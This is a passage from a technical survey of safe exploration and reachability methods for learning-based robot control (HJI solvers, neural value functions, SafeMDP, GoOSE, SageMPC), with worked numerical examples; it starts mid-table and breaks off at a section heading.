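|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 s | 1.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 s | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 s | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The warm-started V is slightly too high here until the calculation converges, so the controller can't use it before then. If the bound had become tighter, the intermediate values would have been too low, which is safe. Earlier research proved that a warm start converges to either the exact answer or an overly cautious one.

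For a drone with two state variables, warm and coarse starts cut the average update from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds when the wind had not changed. After the simulated wind changed, they cut the update from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds, but the total delay was almost as long as before because most of it came from collecting data and training the GP.

Splitting is exact only when the subsystems are self-contained, which they are not at large angles, where pitch and roll affect motion in all directions. The constraint must also split. The walls of a room can be written as separate limits on x and y, but a pillar cannot, because the drone hits it only if its x and y positions are both in the wrong range at once. The wind bound for the x direction can depend only on the x subsystem's state, so it must treat a gust in one corner as if it blew along the whole wall.

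### More processors, or no grid at all

Bansal and colleagues describe a version of the standard HJI solver for graphics processors. The calculation suits these processors because the new value at a grid point depends only on nearby points, so the processor can update thousands at once. This version is as accurate as the standard solver, but it can handle few extra dimensions. At 101 points per dimension, adding one state variable multiplies the number of grid points by 101, which cancels a hundredfold speed-up. A given grid also needs as much memory as before.

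For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues point to the Hopf-Lax formula, which turns the calculation of V at one chosen state into a convex optimisation problem. The method needs no grid and can run in real time, but most machines in this field are nonlinear.

### A neural network in place of the table

*DeepReach* stores V in the weights of a neural network. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, describe a version of it that writes

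V(x, τ) = l(x) + τ · N(x, τ)

where N is the network's output. At τ = 0, this equals the margin l, as it should. Training picks random states and times, computes the slopes of V by automatic differentiation, and measures the *residual*, the amount by which V fails to satisfy the HJI equation. It then changes the weights to make the average residual smaller, starting with short games and moving on to longer ones. Memory now depends on the size of the network and no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

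The residual is never zero everywhere. If V falls more slowly with τ than the equation requires, the learned V can end up above the true one, and a state from which failure is unavoidable can appear safe. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, so this may happen as often as the opposite, harmless error.

Givens and colleagues shift the errors towards the safe side with a method called ConDR. It subtracts a positive quantity from l, so V cannot exceed the present margin. It also trains V to fall faster than the equation requires, by a rate ε. They prove that a perfectly trained V would lie below the true value by at most ετ. Another term in the training objective keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

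For the car, setting ε = 0.1 m/s in a three-second game would use up at most 0.3 m of space, and in return the result tolerates some error in the model. At 4 m/s with D = 0.2, V drops by 2.2 m for each extra metre per second of speed, so this ε covers an error of about 0.045 m/s² in the disturbance bound.

Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on simulated systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables. It classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach or a variant that also learns from simulated MPC runs, and it had the fewest collisions. Every test used a horizon of one time unit, so the results don't cover what happens after that.

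*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids using the slopes of V, which a network may get wrong even where V is accurate. It learns V backwards in time, one window of steps after another. Its benchmarks have up to 80 dimensions. The method requires dynamics in which the control input and the disturbance enter linearly.

### Learning the value function by trial and error

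Reinforcement learning can approximate V from simulated experience, without equations for the dynamics. The recursion for V has to change first, because repeated updates with the original one need not settle down from an arbitrary start. In 2019, Fisac and several co-authors proposed a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(x′) }

Here x′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1. Each full update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so learning can converge.

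The discount gives more weight to the near future, which makes V too optimistic. With D = 1, the car at 5 m and 4 m/s hits the wall, and its true V is −3. With one update per second and γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −1.6. With γ = 0.5, it is +2.4, so the car is wrongly counted as safe. This can be avoided during training by raising γ towards 1, or by multiplying the margin at time t by γᵗ, which changes the margin's size but not its sign.

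Ganai and colleagues list the largest systems with published results. Fisac's method handled 18 state variables, and a later one handled 112, including readings from a laser scanner. Neither included a disturbance, so neither covers the worst case that the HJI game was meant to cover. The learner also has to crash many times to find where the safe set ends, so training has to happen in a simulator, and the result depends on how well the simulator matches the machine.

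### Checking a network after training

In ConDR's test, if the residual is at most δ everywhere, the engineer can raise the threshold for V from zero to δT, where T is the horizon, and every state above the new threshold is safe for time T. For the car, a residual of 0.1 m/s over three seconds would again raise the threshold by 0.3 m. But a computer can evaluate the residual at only finitely many points, so the resulting certificate is only probabilistic, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge.

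*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) works directly with random samples. Even a good network will be badly wrong in a few states, so the paper's methods let the engineer accept some of these outliers, though this weakens the guarantee. Lin and Bansal also prove that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of *scenario optimisation*, which fits a bound to random cases and then gives an upper limit on how often new cases can violate it.

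Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use scenario optimisation both before and during operation. For a violation rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, the number of samples must be at least

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities being fitted. For ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this comes to 1,582 samples. Bounding all 50 steps of a trajectory jointly means d = 50 and 11,382 samples. The state dimension does not appear in the formula, which is why the approach scales.

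Before operation, Smith and colleagues measure how far trajectories from nearby starting points drift apart, and use this to certify a cautious set. During operation, if the system is outside this set, their method draws random states in a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the learned policy from each. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball and repeats. If the system is inside a ball with no failed runs, it keeps using the learned policy; otherwise, a planner steers it back towards a certified region. In simulated drone races with 12 state variables, this led to more successful overtaking than the comparison methods.

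The certificate limits the average failure rate over the sampled states, but a safety filter intervenes at the boundary. If 1% of all states are wrongly certified and all of them lie in a strip along the boundary that holds 5% of the states, a learner that repeatedly approaches the boundary could face a failure rate of 20%. The dynamics in this work are also deterministic and free of disturbances. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete shrinking procedure to future work.

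Formal verification checks a safety condition at every state rather than at a sample of states. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) builds safety filters from networks designed for this. A solver translates the network and the safety condition into a mixed-integer program, in which whole-number variables can record, for example, whether each artificial neuron is on or off. It then either finds a state that violates the condition or proves that none exists. A hundred such neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but the worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

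*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) alternates between training a certificate and checking it. A search across the state space finds states where the certificate fails, and training corrects these failures before the computationally intensive formal check. The pipeline also learns the closed-loop dynamics from data, so the proof is about a neural network's model of the machine. This raises the same question that the GP's error bounds were meant to answer, which is how far a learned model can be trusted.

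The last column of this table counts state variables, and every entry except the first refers to simulations:

| Method | Cost in advance | Cost per control step | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJI on one grid | Exponential in the dimension; 0.83 GB for four variables | Table lookup | 6 |
| HJI with splitting and warm starts | 4.8 minutes, then 2 minutes per update | Table lookup | 10 |
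| SafeMPC | Terminal set, backup controller, Lipschitz constants | Non-convex program; no published time | 4 |
| MPC with sampled functions | Terminal set, choice of sample size | 105 ms per solver iteration | 2 |
| ConDR | Training a network | One network evaluation with slopes | 13 |
| Gradient-free neural solver | Training a network | Network evaluation | 80 |
| V from reinforcement learning | Many simulated trials, including crashes | Network evaluation | 112, with laser readings and no disturbance |
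| Learned policy with sampled certificates | Training and thousands of simulated trajectories | Lookup, or a new batch of simulations near the boundary | 12 |

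## Exploring a grid by sampling where uncertainty is greatest

A grid takes a lot of computation, but it makes it possible to prove that learning will be complete. With finitely many cells, an algorithm can determine whether each one is safe until none is left. SafeMDP, published by Turchetta and colleagues in 2016, works this way. Its name refers to a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of states and actions. The rover's moves are known, but it has to learn the safety feature r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h in any cell s that it visits.

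### Three tests for a new cell

Let S be the set of cells accepted so far, d(s, s′) the distance between two cells, and L a limit on how much r can change per unit of distance. A new cell s has to pass three tests:

- *Safe*: some cell s′ in S satisfies r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, so r(s) is at least h even if the estimate of r(s′) is too high by ε.
- *Reachable*: a single move leads from a cell in S to s.
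- *Returnable*: a path leads from s back to S through cells that pass the safety test.

Repeating the tests until no more cells pass gives R(ε), the set that a complete exploration must find. Because r is unknown, SafeMDP replaces r(s′) − ε with the lower end of a confidence interval from a Gaussian process.

The algorithm also intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so the lower end never falls and an accepted cell stays accepted. With this rule, the guaranteed braking at 15 m on the wet road would not have dropped after the first measurement. Like SafeMPC's reuse of old plans, intersecting the intervals is valid if the confidence bound holds after every update.

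### Measuring where the safe set could grow

The rule for choosing the next measurement comes from SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. A therapist can try any pattern at any time, so SafeOpt needs only the safety test. SafeMDP adds the other two tests because a rover has to drive to each measurement site and away again.

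An *expander* is an accepted cell where a high enough measurement could certify at least one new cell. This is the case when the upper end of its interval minus L·d(s, s′) is at least h for some cell s′ that has not yet passed the safety test. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, moves there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε. SafeOpt uses the same rule but also considers cells that might hold the best value, because its purpose is to optimise.

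For example, take five cells in a row, a threshold of 0, and an r that changes by at most 1 between neighbouring cells. The rover can drive both ways between neighbours, except that cell 5 lies below a ledge. It can roll down from cell 4 but cannot climb back. The engineer knows that cells 1 and 2 are safe. The intervals for r in the accepted cells are:

| Cell | First iteration | Expander? | Second iteration | Expander? |
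|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 to 1.9 | No: 1.9 − 2 < 0 | 0.4 to 1.8 | No: 1.8 − 3 < 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 2.3 | Yes: 2.3 − 1 ≥ 0 | 1.3 to 1.7 | No: 1.7 − 2 < 0 |
| 3 | Not yet accepted | | 0.2 to 2.6 | Yes: 2.6 − 1 ≥ 0 |

In the first iteration, cell 1 has the widest interval, but cell 3 is two cells away from it, so even the highest value in that interval would not certify a new cell. The rover therefore measures cell 2, which raises the lower end of that cell's interval to 1.3. Cell 3 must then have an r of at least 0.3, so it passes the safety test, and the rover can drive there and back.

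In the second iteration, the rover measures cell 3 and finds that r lies between 2.1 and 2.5. This certifies that r is at least 1.1 in cell 4 and at least 0.1 in cell 5. Cell 4 joins the accepted set. Cell 5 passes the safety test but fails the return test, so the rover never goes there. No cell with unknown safety remains, so there are no expanders and the search ends.

### The guarantee and its price

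Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never visits an unsafe cell, and that after at most t* measurements it has accepted every cell in R(ε) and none outside R(0). The proof requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of r, bounded noise, and starting cells connected by safe paths. The number t* is the smallest integer for which

t* / (β γ) ≥ C·N / ε²

Here N is the number of cells in R(0), γ is the information capacity after t* measurements, and β sets the width of the confidence intervals. The constant C is 8/ln(1 + 1/λ²) for noise of size λ.

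The factor N comes from an argument about stages:

1. While the accepted set stays the same, each measurement narrows the intervals, and after a limited number of measurements every expander's interval is at most ε wide.
2. If a cell of R(ε) were still missing at that point, one of the expanders would certify a new cell. The set therefore grows, or exploration is complete.
3. The set can grow at most N times.

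Halving the width of the cells multiplies N by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. Suppose that λ = 0.1, ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 10, and keep β and γ fixed for simplicity. The bound then comes to about 867 measurements per cell:

| Cells per dimension | Two dimensions | Bound on measurements | Four dimensions | Bound on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 cells | 87,000 | 10,000 cells | 8.7 million |
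| 20 | 400 cells | 350,000 | 160,000 cells | 139 million |

In reality β and γ grow with the number of measurements, so the bound rises somewhat faster than the number of cells.

Much of this total is an artefact of the proof, which counts a full set of measurements for every stage, although old measurements remain useful when the set grows. The same inequalities show that, over the whole run, at most Cβγ/ε² measurements can fall on cells whose interval is wider than ε. Any other measurement comes just after the set has grown or once exploration is complete, so there are at most N of these before the end. The total is then about 867 + N, or fewer than 1,000 measurements for 100 cells. This tighter count still grows with the number of cells once N is large.

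A coarse grid can stop exploration early, because an accepted cell can certify its neighbour only if its r exceeds the threshold by at least ε plus L times the distance between them. If the cells in the row were twice as wide, r could change by 2 from one to the next. Cell 2, where r is at most 1.7, could then never certify cell 3, so the rover would stay in cells 1 and 2. The theorem would still hold because R(ε) would also shrink to those two cells.

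### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into 8,400 cells one metre wide. Earlier work on the same task used cells 20 metres wide, each covering the area of 400 of SafeMDP's cells.

The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of 0.47 m from one cell to the next. Driving downhill is always allowed, so the rover can enter a crater in one corner but not leave it. The rover does not know the terrain in advance. It models the height as a Gaussian process and derives the slope between two cells from their heights.

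Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| Most uncertain safe move, without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No return test | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | Drove over the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
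| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after exploring for a while |

The methods in the first two rows were both safe but measured in different places, so comparing them shows what the expanders contribute. The method without a safety test checked that it could return, but this check excluded nothing because the method assumed every slope on the map was passable.

The confidence intervals in this test were far narrower than the theorem demands. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the theorem requires

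β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where B bounds the squared norm of r. For B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, √β is about 1,540 after 525 measurements. With a band that wide and the rover's measurement noise of 7.5 cm, determining the height of a single cell to within 0.47 m would take some 60,000 measurements of that cell. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which by the same formula means 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that this choice aims for safety at each iteration separately, not over all iterations together.

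They also accepted cells directly from the Gaussian process's intervals, without using L, and had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration. The run is therefore evidence that the tests and the expanders work well together on one map, but the theorem's probability of safety does not apply to it.

### Replacing the map with a Lyapunov function

When the dynamics are unknown, an exact search for a path back is impossible. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) replaces the search with a *Lyapunov function*, a function v of the state that is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. If a policy π makes v fall at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, the system can't leave this region and moves towards the goal. It is therefore enough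 to check one step from each state instead of a whole path.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already used this idea to learn a policy's region of attraction from experiments that stay inside it. Berkenkamp and colleagues also improve the policy as they learn, which can enlarge the region.

The Gaussian process gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the next value of v is at most

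u = v(μ) + L_v βσ

A computer can test only finitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point in the region, it requires

u < v(x) − Kτ, with K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

The margin Kτ covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes v at the current state by at most L_v τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, and so the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, where L_f is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

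The one-dimensional system x⁺ = x + u + d from the SafeMPC example, where u is the input, shows how large this margin can be. Let the policy be u = −0.5x and let v be |x|. As before, the confidence term is 0.05, the mean of d is zero and d has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Then L_v = 1, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 0.5, so K = 2.65. The check becomes

0.5|x| + 0.05 < |x| − 2.65τ

and it succeeds only if |x| > 0.1 + 5.3τ. With grid points 0.02 apart, τ is 0.01 and every state farther than 0.153 from the goal passes. With grid points 0.2 apart, the state has to be farther than 0.63 away.

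States close to the goal always fail the check, because v is already almost zero there and can't decrease by a fixed amount. The algorithm accepts an initial region around the goal without this check, assuming that a known policy is safe there. If that region runs from −0.2 to 0.2, it covers all the failing states near the goal on the fine grid, but the coarse grid leaves states between 0.2 and 0.63 uncertified.

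The number of grid points grows faster than exponentially with the number of state variables, because each added variable also requires a finer spacing. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in all the state variables, so keeping τ at 0.01 with four variables requires a spacing of 0.005 in each. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the grid has about 26 billion points, compared with 100 in one dimension.

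### Exploring inside the certified region

Once the algorithm has certified a region v(x) ≤ c, it chooses measurements inside that region. An exploratory action may raise v, as long as the upper bound on the next value of v is at most c. The system then stays in the region, and the policy can bring it back towards the goal. Among all such state-action pairs, including those that are not expanders, the algorithm measures the one with the widest interval for the next value of v.

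Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a result with the same structure as SafeMDP's for an idealised version of the algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies within the policy's true region of attraction, no exploratory action takes the system out of that region, and exploration finds everything that an ideal learner with accuracy ε could find. The ideal learner is restricted to the same grid, Lipschitz constants and Lyapunov function v, so a badly shaped v can leave much of the true region of attraction undiscovered even though the theorem holds.

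The number of measurements again grows with the number of cells, which now count combinations of state and action. For a pendulum with two state variables and one input, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight. The printed theorem also divides the bound by L_v², so a steeper v would need fewer measurements. The proof in the appendix multiplies by L_v² instead. This makes sense because a steeper v turns the same uncertainty about the next state into a wider interval.

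Two of the proof's assumptions are difficult to meet. The algorithm has to find the policy with the largest certifiable region, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable in general. The sampling rule also assumes that the machine can reach any chosen state in the region, and they acknowledge that unreachable states limit any real exploration.

The practical version gives up the exploration guarantee. It first improves the policy's performance by gradient descent, with a penalty where v might not fall enough, and then computes the largest region it can certify for the new policy. If the region shrinks, the machine can return to the previous policy. These calculations don't have to run in real time, because the machine can keep using any certified policy for as long as necessary.

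They tested this version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The model behind the initial policy assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the policy used too little force and was safe only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy balanced it much better than the first.

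The researchers again fixed β at 2, this time as a direct multiplier of σ. They state that this gives a high probability that v decreases at each state individually, rather than at all states together. A region of attraction needs v to decrease at every state, so the experiment lacks the theorem's safety guarantee as well as its exploration guarantee.

### Learning only what the task requires

In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues objected that SafeMDP, SafeOpt and similar methods learn the whole safe set as a substitute for the real goal, and so waste measurements on parts of its boundary that are irrelevant to the task. In the row of five cells, for example, SafeMDP explores as far as cell 4 even if the rover's task is in cell 1.

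Their remedy, GoOSE (for "goal-oriented safe exploration"), works as an addition to an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. It keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the cells that are safe even if r is as low as the intervals allow. The optimistic set contains the cells that might still turn out to be safe. GoOSE then proceeds as follows:

1. The ordinary algorithm suggests a cell from the optimistic set.
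2. If this cell is also in the pessimistic set, the machine goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the cells of unknown safety by how useful they are for reaching the suggestion, for example by the cost of a route through them. It finds the highest-ranked ones that a measurement in the pessimistic set might certify, and measures the most uncertain cell that could do so.
4. It repeats this until it has accepted the suggested cell or shown that it can't certify the cell at accuracy ε. In the second case, the ordinary algorithm makes a new suggestion.

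GoOSE also avoids a delay in SafeMDP, which in each iteration accepts only cells one move away from the existing set. Suppose the available intervals already certify a chain of 100 cells, each from the one before it. Starting from the first cell, SafeMDP needs 99 iterations to accept the rest, while GoOSE repeats the tests within one iteration and accepts them all.

The theorem for GoOSE has the same worst-case bound as the theorem for SafeMDP, including its dependence on the number of cells, because a task may require the entire map. If the ranking treats every cell as equally useful, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does. The number of measurements GoOSE saves therefore depends on the task and the ranking, but its guarantee is the same for all of them.

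Turchetta and colleagues first measured these savings on 800 artificial maps between 20 and 90 cells wide. To find a first safe path to a given goal, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. They then used maps from 16 places on Mars, with cells 10 metres wide and 100 to 150 cells along each side, and tried four pairs of start and goal on each. A third algorithm, SEO, tries to keep the cost of exploration low but can't guarantee that it will find a path. The results on Mars, as a percentage of SafeMDP's, were:

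| Algorithm | Measurements to first path | Cost of exploration | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account, so the comparison shows how much is lost by ignoring one. SEO drives relatively little, whereas GoOSE minimises the number of measurements and may drive a long way for each. Turchetta and colleagues note, however, that GoOSE's ranking could be made to favour cells near the rover.

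Before each Mars test, the researchers tuned the kernel with 1,000 noisy height measurements from random places on the map, which they say could come from satellite images. They fixed β at 3 and attributed that value to the 2016 paper, which used 2. The theorem requires much wider intervals than either value gives, so confidence in the rover's safety in these tests has to come from experience with similar maps.

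In a separate test, GoOSE searched for the highest point of random functions without trying points below a safety threshold. It approached the best safe value faster than SafeOpt and its successor StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe set is longer and includes more points that are irrelevant to the search.

### The most uncertain point may tell us little

GoOSE and SafeMDP both narrow the choice to useful cells and then take the most uncertain one. But uncertainty about a cell is a poor measure of how much it would tell us about the cells beyond the boundary. Suppose that the car on the wet road has braked once at 10 m and may brake anywhere between 0 and 12 m, and the engineer wants to know the braking shortfall at 15 m. With the same kernel and noise as before, the two ends of the permitted stretch compare as follows:

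| Next measurement | Uncertainty there beforehand (m/s²) | Uncertainty at 15 m afterwards (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 m | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| At 12 m | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The initial uncertainty at 15 m was 0.80 m/s². Pure uncertainty sampling would choose 0 m, which would reveal almost nothing about the road ahead. The expander rule would usually exclude 0 m because it is too far from the boundary to certify anything new, but the rule can still make a similar mistake when choosing among expanders.

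*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for reducing uncertainty at a given set of target points, which may lie outside the permitted region. From the points the learner may measure, the method chooses the one expected to reduce that uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments with Gaussian processes, two versions of this rule reduced uncertainty at the targets faster than uncertainty sampling did, and the advantage grew as the targets took up a smaller part of the space.

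They prove that, under certain conditions on the kernel and the noise, the uncertainty at every target falls towards the smallest value that measurements in the permitted region can achieve, which may be well above zero. If the car could brake only at 10 m, even unlimited measurements there would leave a standard deviation of 0.80 m/s² at 15 m.

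## How the approaches compare, and exploration guarantees without a grid

Turchetta and colleagues noted in 2019 that the methods of Akametalu, Koller and their co-authors had safety proofs for continuous spaces, but that proofs of complete exploration still relied on dividing the space into cells.

Akametalu and colleagues still compute V on a grid, but the grid only affects how accurately their solver locates the edge of the safe set. The learner can take measurements anywhere inside that set.

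In the pendulum experiments of Koller and colleagues, SafeMPC steered the pendulum toward uncertain states, but there is no proof that this exploration eventually learns everything. When SafeMPC finds no valid plan to an uncertain state, it may be because no safe plan exists, the predicted ellipsoids are too wide, or the solver missed a plan, and the algorithm can't determine which.

### A continuous space with an unknown constraint

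*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves its exploration guarantee without the grid cells used in earlier proofs. The robot's dynamics are known exactly and can be nonlinear. The constraint q(x) ≥ 0 is unknown, but the robot can take a noisy measurement of q wherever it chooses.

As in GoOSE, there is a pessimistic set and an optimistic set. Here the pessimistic set contains the points with l ≥ 0 and the optimistic set those with u ≥ ε, where l and u are the GP's lower and upper bounds on q. The robot may visit any point that it can reach from a known safe region and return from within a fixed time, as long as it stays in the pessimistic set throughout.

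It measures at any such point where u − l ≥ ε and stops when none are left. Because it doesn't have to choose the most uncertain expander each time, as SafeMDP does, planning is easier for a vehicle that has to drive to each point.

The number of measurements is at most about Cβγ/ε², with the same C as for SafeMDP. With the earlier values (λ = 0.1, ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 10), this bound is 867 measurements for the whole space, whereas SafeMDP's was 867 for each cell. The information capacity γ still grows with the size and dimension of the space, so exploration in high dimensions can take many measurements even without a grid.

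### Why the boundary is enough

A bound on the number of measurements would be worthless if the robot could stop too early. Suppose it has stopped, but there is still a point that it could visit according to the optimistic set and not according to the pessimistic one. The proof shows that this is impossible:

1. A path leads from the safe region to this point, with u ≥ ε all along it.
2. The path has to leave the pessimistic region somewhere, and l = 0 at the place where it does.
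3. At that place, u − l ≥ ε.
4. The robot could have visited that place and taken a measurement there, so it should not have stopped.

For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and q lies between 0 and 0.5 at the edge of the pessimistic region. The robot measures there. If the lower bound rises, the edge moves outwards. If the interval instead shrinks to between 0 and 0.15, exploration ends at that edge because the true margin there is less than ε.

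The argument only uses the uncertainty at the boundary, so the robot can ignore much of the interior. On a coarse grid, SafeMDP can stop exploring early because neighbouring cells are too far apart. The argument also avoids this problem, because the next point on a continuous path is arbitrarily close.

But the robot must be able to approach the boundary and come back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid it. They show that *locally controllable* systems, which can make small corrections in every direction around a planned path, don't have this problem. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally qualify. The proof assumes unlimited inputs, and they suggest handling input limits by treating the input as part of the state.

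### SageMPC

SageMPC is an algorithm for a robot with a goal. In each round, it finds the best resting place in the optimistic region and the best one in the pessimistic region. If the pessimistic one is at least as good, the robot goes there and is finished. Otherwise, the robot measures at a sufficiently uncertain point close to the optimistic one.

After each measurement, the robot plans again from where it is, without first returning to the safe region. Every plan includes a way back to that region. If the robot can't reach an informative point from its current position, it follows its last plan back and searches from there.

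Unlike SafeMPC, this controller is recursively feasible. The dynamics are known and the algorithm intersects each new confidence interval with the old ones, so a model update can never invalidate a return plan.

Prajapat and colleagues tested three variants on a simulated wheeled robot, with 40 runs in 10 random environments for each task. All three explored everything they safely could. The variant that returned home after every measurement was the slowest, and the one that also used a known Lipschitz constant was the fastest. In a separate test, a simulated car that had to get around a large unknown obstacle took 146 measurements, and its slowest plan took 259 milliseconds to compute.

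These results are weak evidence about the probability of an accident on real ground. The researchers drew the environments from a GP, so the robot's GP model was well suited to them. They fixed β at 3, which gives a band of 1.7 standard deviations, and didn't intersect the intervals, although the proof of recursive feasibility relies on intersecting them. They also compared SageMPC only with its own variants.

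SageMPC extends the approach of SafeMDP and GoOSE to continuous spaces. It doesn't solve Koller's problem, in which the locations of the walls are known but the robot's dynamics are not.

### Learning the dynamics completely

When the dynamics are unknown, a robot can't simply drive to the most informative state, because it would need the model it is trying to learn. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accepts a plan only if it is safe and returns to a safe region under every model consistent with the confidence bounds. At least one of these models must also predict that the plan passes through a state where the dynamics are uncertain.

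Suppose the cart with the badly calibrated motor plans three moves of 0.3 to take a measurement at 0.9. The plan is useful even if the cart misses 0.9, because the size of the miss shows how far off the motor's calibration is. Arriving at 0.96, for example, would show that the motor is about 7% too strong.

To make this precise, let ε_c be the smallest uncertainty that makes a measurement worthwhile. If the uncertainty were below ε_c everywhere on the true path, the true path would stay close to the planned one, so the uncertainty on the planned path would be small too. A plan of H steps is therefore certain to produce a worthwhile measurement if it passes through a state whose uncertainty is at least

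ε_d = ε_c + L_w (1 + a + a² + … + aᴴ⁻¹)(ε_c + w), with a = L + L_w

Here w is the largest possible noise, L bounds how fast the next state changes with the current one, and L_w bounds how fast the uncertainty changes from point to point.

For L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and no noise, ε_d is 1.6 times ε_c for a 5-step plan and 117 times ε_c for a 50-step plan. With noise of up to 0.01, ε_d for a 50-step plan is at least 1.16, however small ε_c is. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker for long plans, unless the system is stable enough to damp its own deviations.

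Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint and exploration finishes after a limited number of rounds. By then, the robot can certify every policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε, possibly after a few extra steps to reach the right starting point. The margin ε can't be smaller than a certain multiple of the noise.

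The theorem is also restricted to policies that the robot can reach by gradually changing one it already knows to be safe, without passing through an unsafe one. It may not cover a lap around a pillar, for example, because the lap can't be shrunk gradually to a short trip near home without some intermediate path hitting the pillar.

Prajapat and colleagues address Koller's problem without resets and prove that exploration is complete. They believe theirs is the first finite-time analysis of this kind, and list SafeMPC among the controllers that typically lack one. They credit Soloperto and co-authors with an earlier exploration guarantee for predictive control, but it holds only as time goes to infinity and doesn't allow for probabilistic noise.

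### What the proof requires

The robot must be given a bound on the RKHS norm of each component of the dynamics, which engineers generally can't supply. It also needs a safe region that some controller can stop it from leaving under every model still considered possible. Inside that region, each of these models must be steerable from any state to any other.

The proof also assumes that the solver finds a suitable plan whenever one exists. If the solver misses one, the robot is still safe, as it is with SafeMPC, but it may stop exploring too soon. The same applies to SageMPC.

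Prajapat and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs a large number of measurements in the worst case. For the squared exponential kernel, the lower bound contains the factor ln(B/ε) to the power of n/2, where n is the number of state variables. Their own algorithm's bound contains ln(1/ε) to the power of 2n. They describe this as close to optimal, but the gap is wide for larger systems. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and six state variables, the factor is about 98 in the lower bound and about 91 million in the algorithm's bound.

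A robot with a task rarely needs a complete model of the dynamics. SageDynX, the version for this case, stops exploring when the reward that the robot can already guarantee is close to the best reward that any plausible model allows. Stopping early in this way requires the dynamics inside the safe region to be known already to within ε_c.

SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated car with four, using ten random seeds each. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects. In both tasks, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as either a controller that never learned or one that explored before pursuing the task. Computing a plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a laptop. The implementation checks plans against functions sampled from the GP, so it also depends on having enough samples.

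Two 2026 papers continue work on this problem. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* aims to collect informative data without breaking a constraint, given a known linear model with an unknown remainder. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* assumes the model is completely unknown but lets the system start each trial in any state, as in Koller and colleagues' first pendulum experiment.

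### When moves go wrong at random

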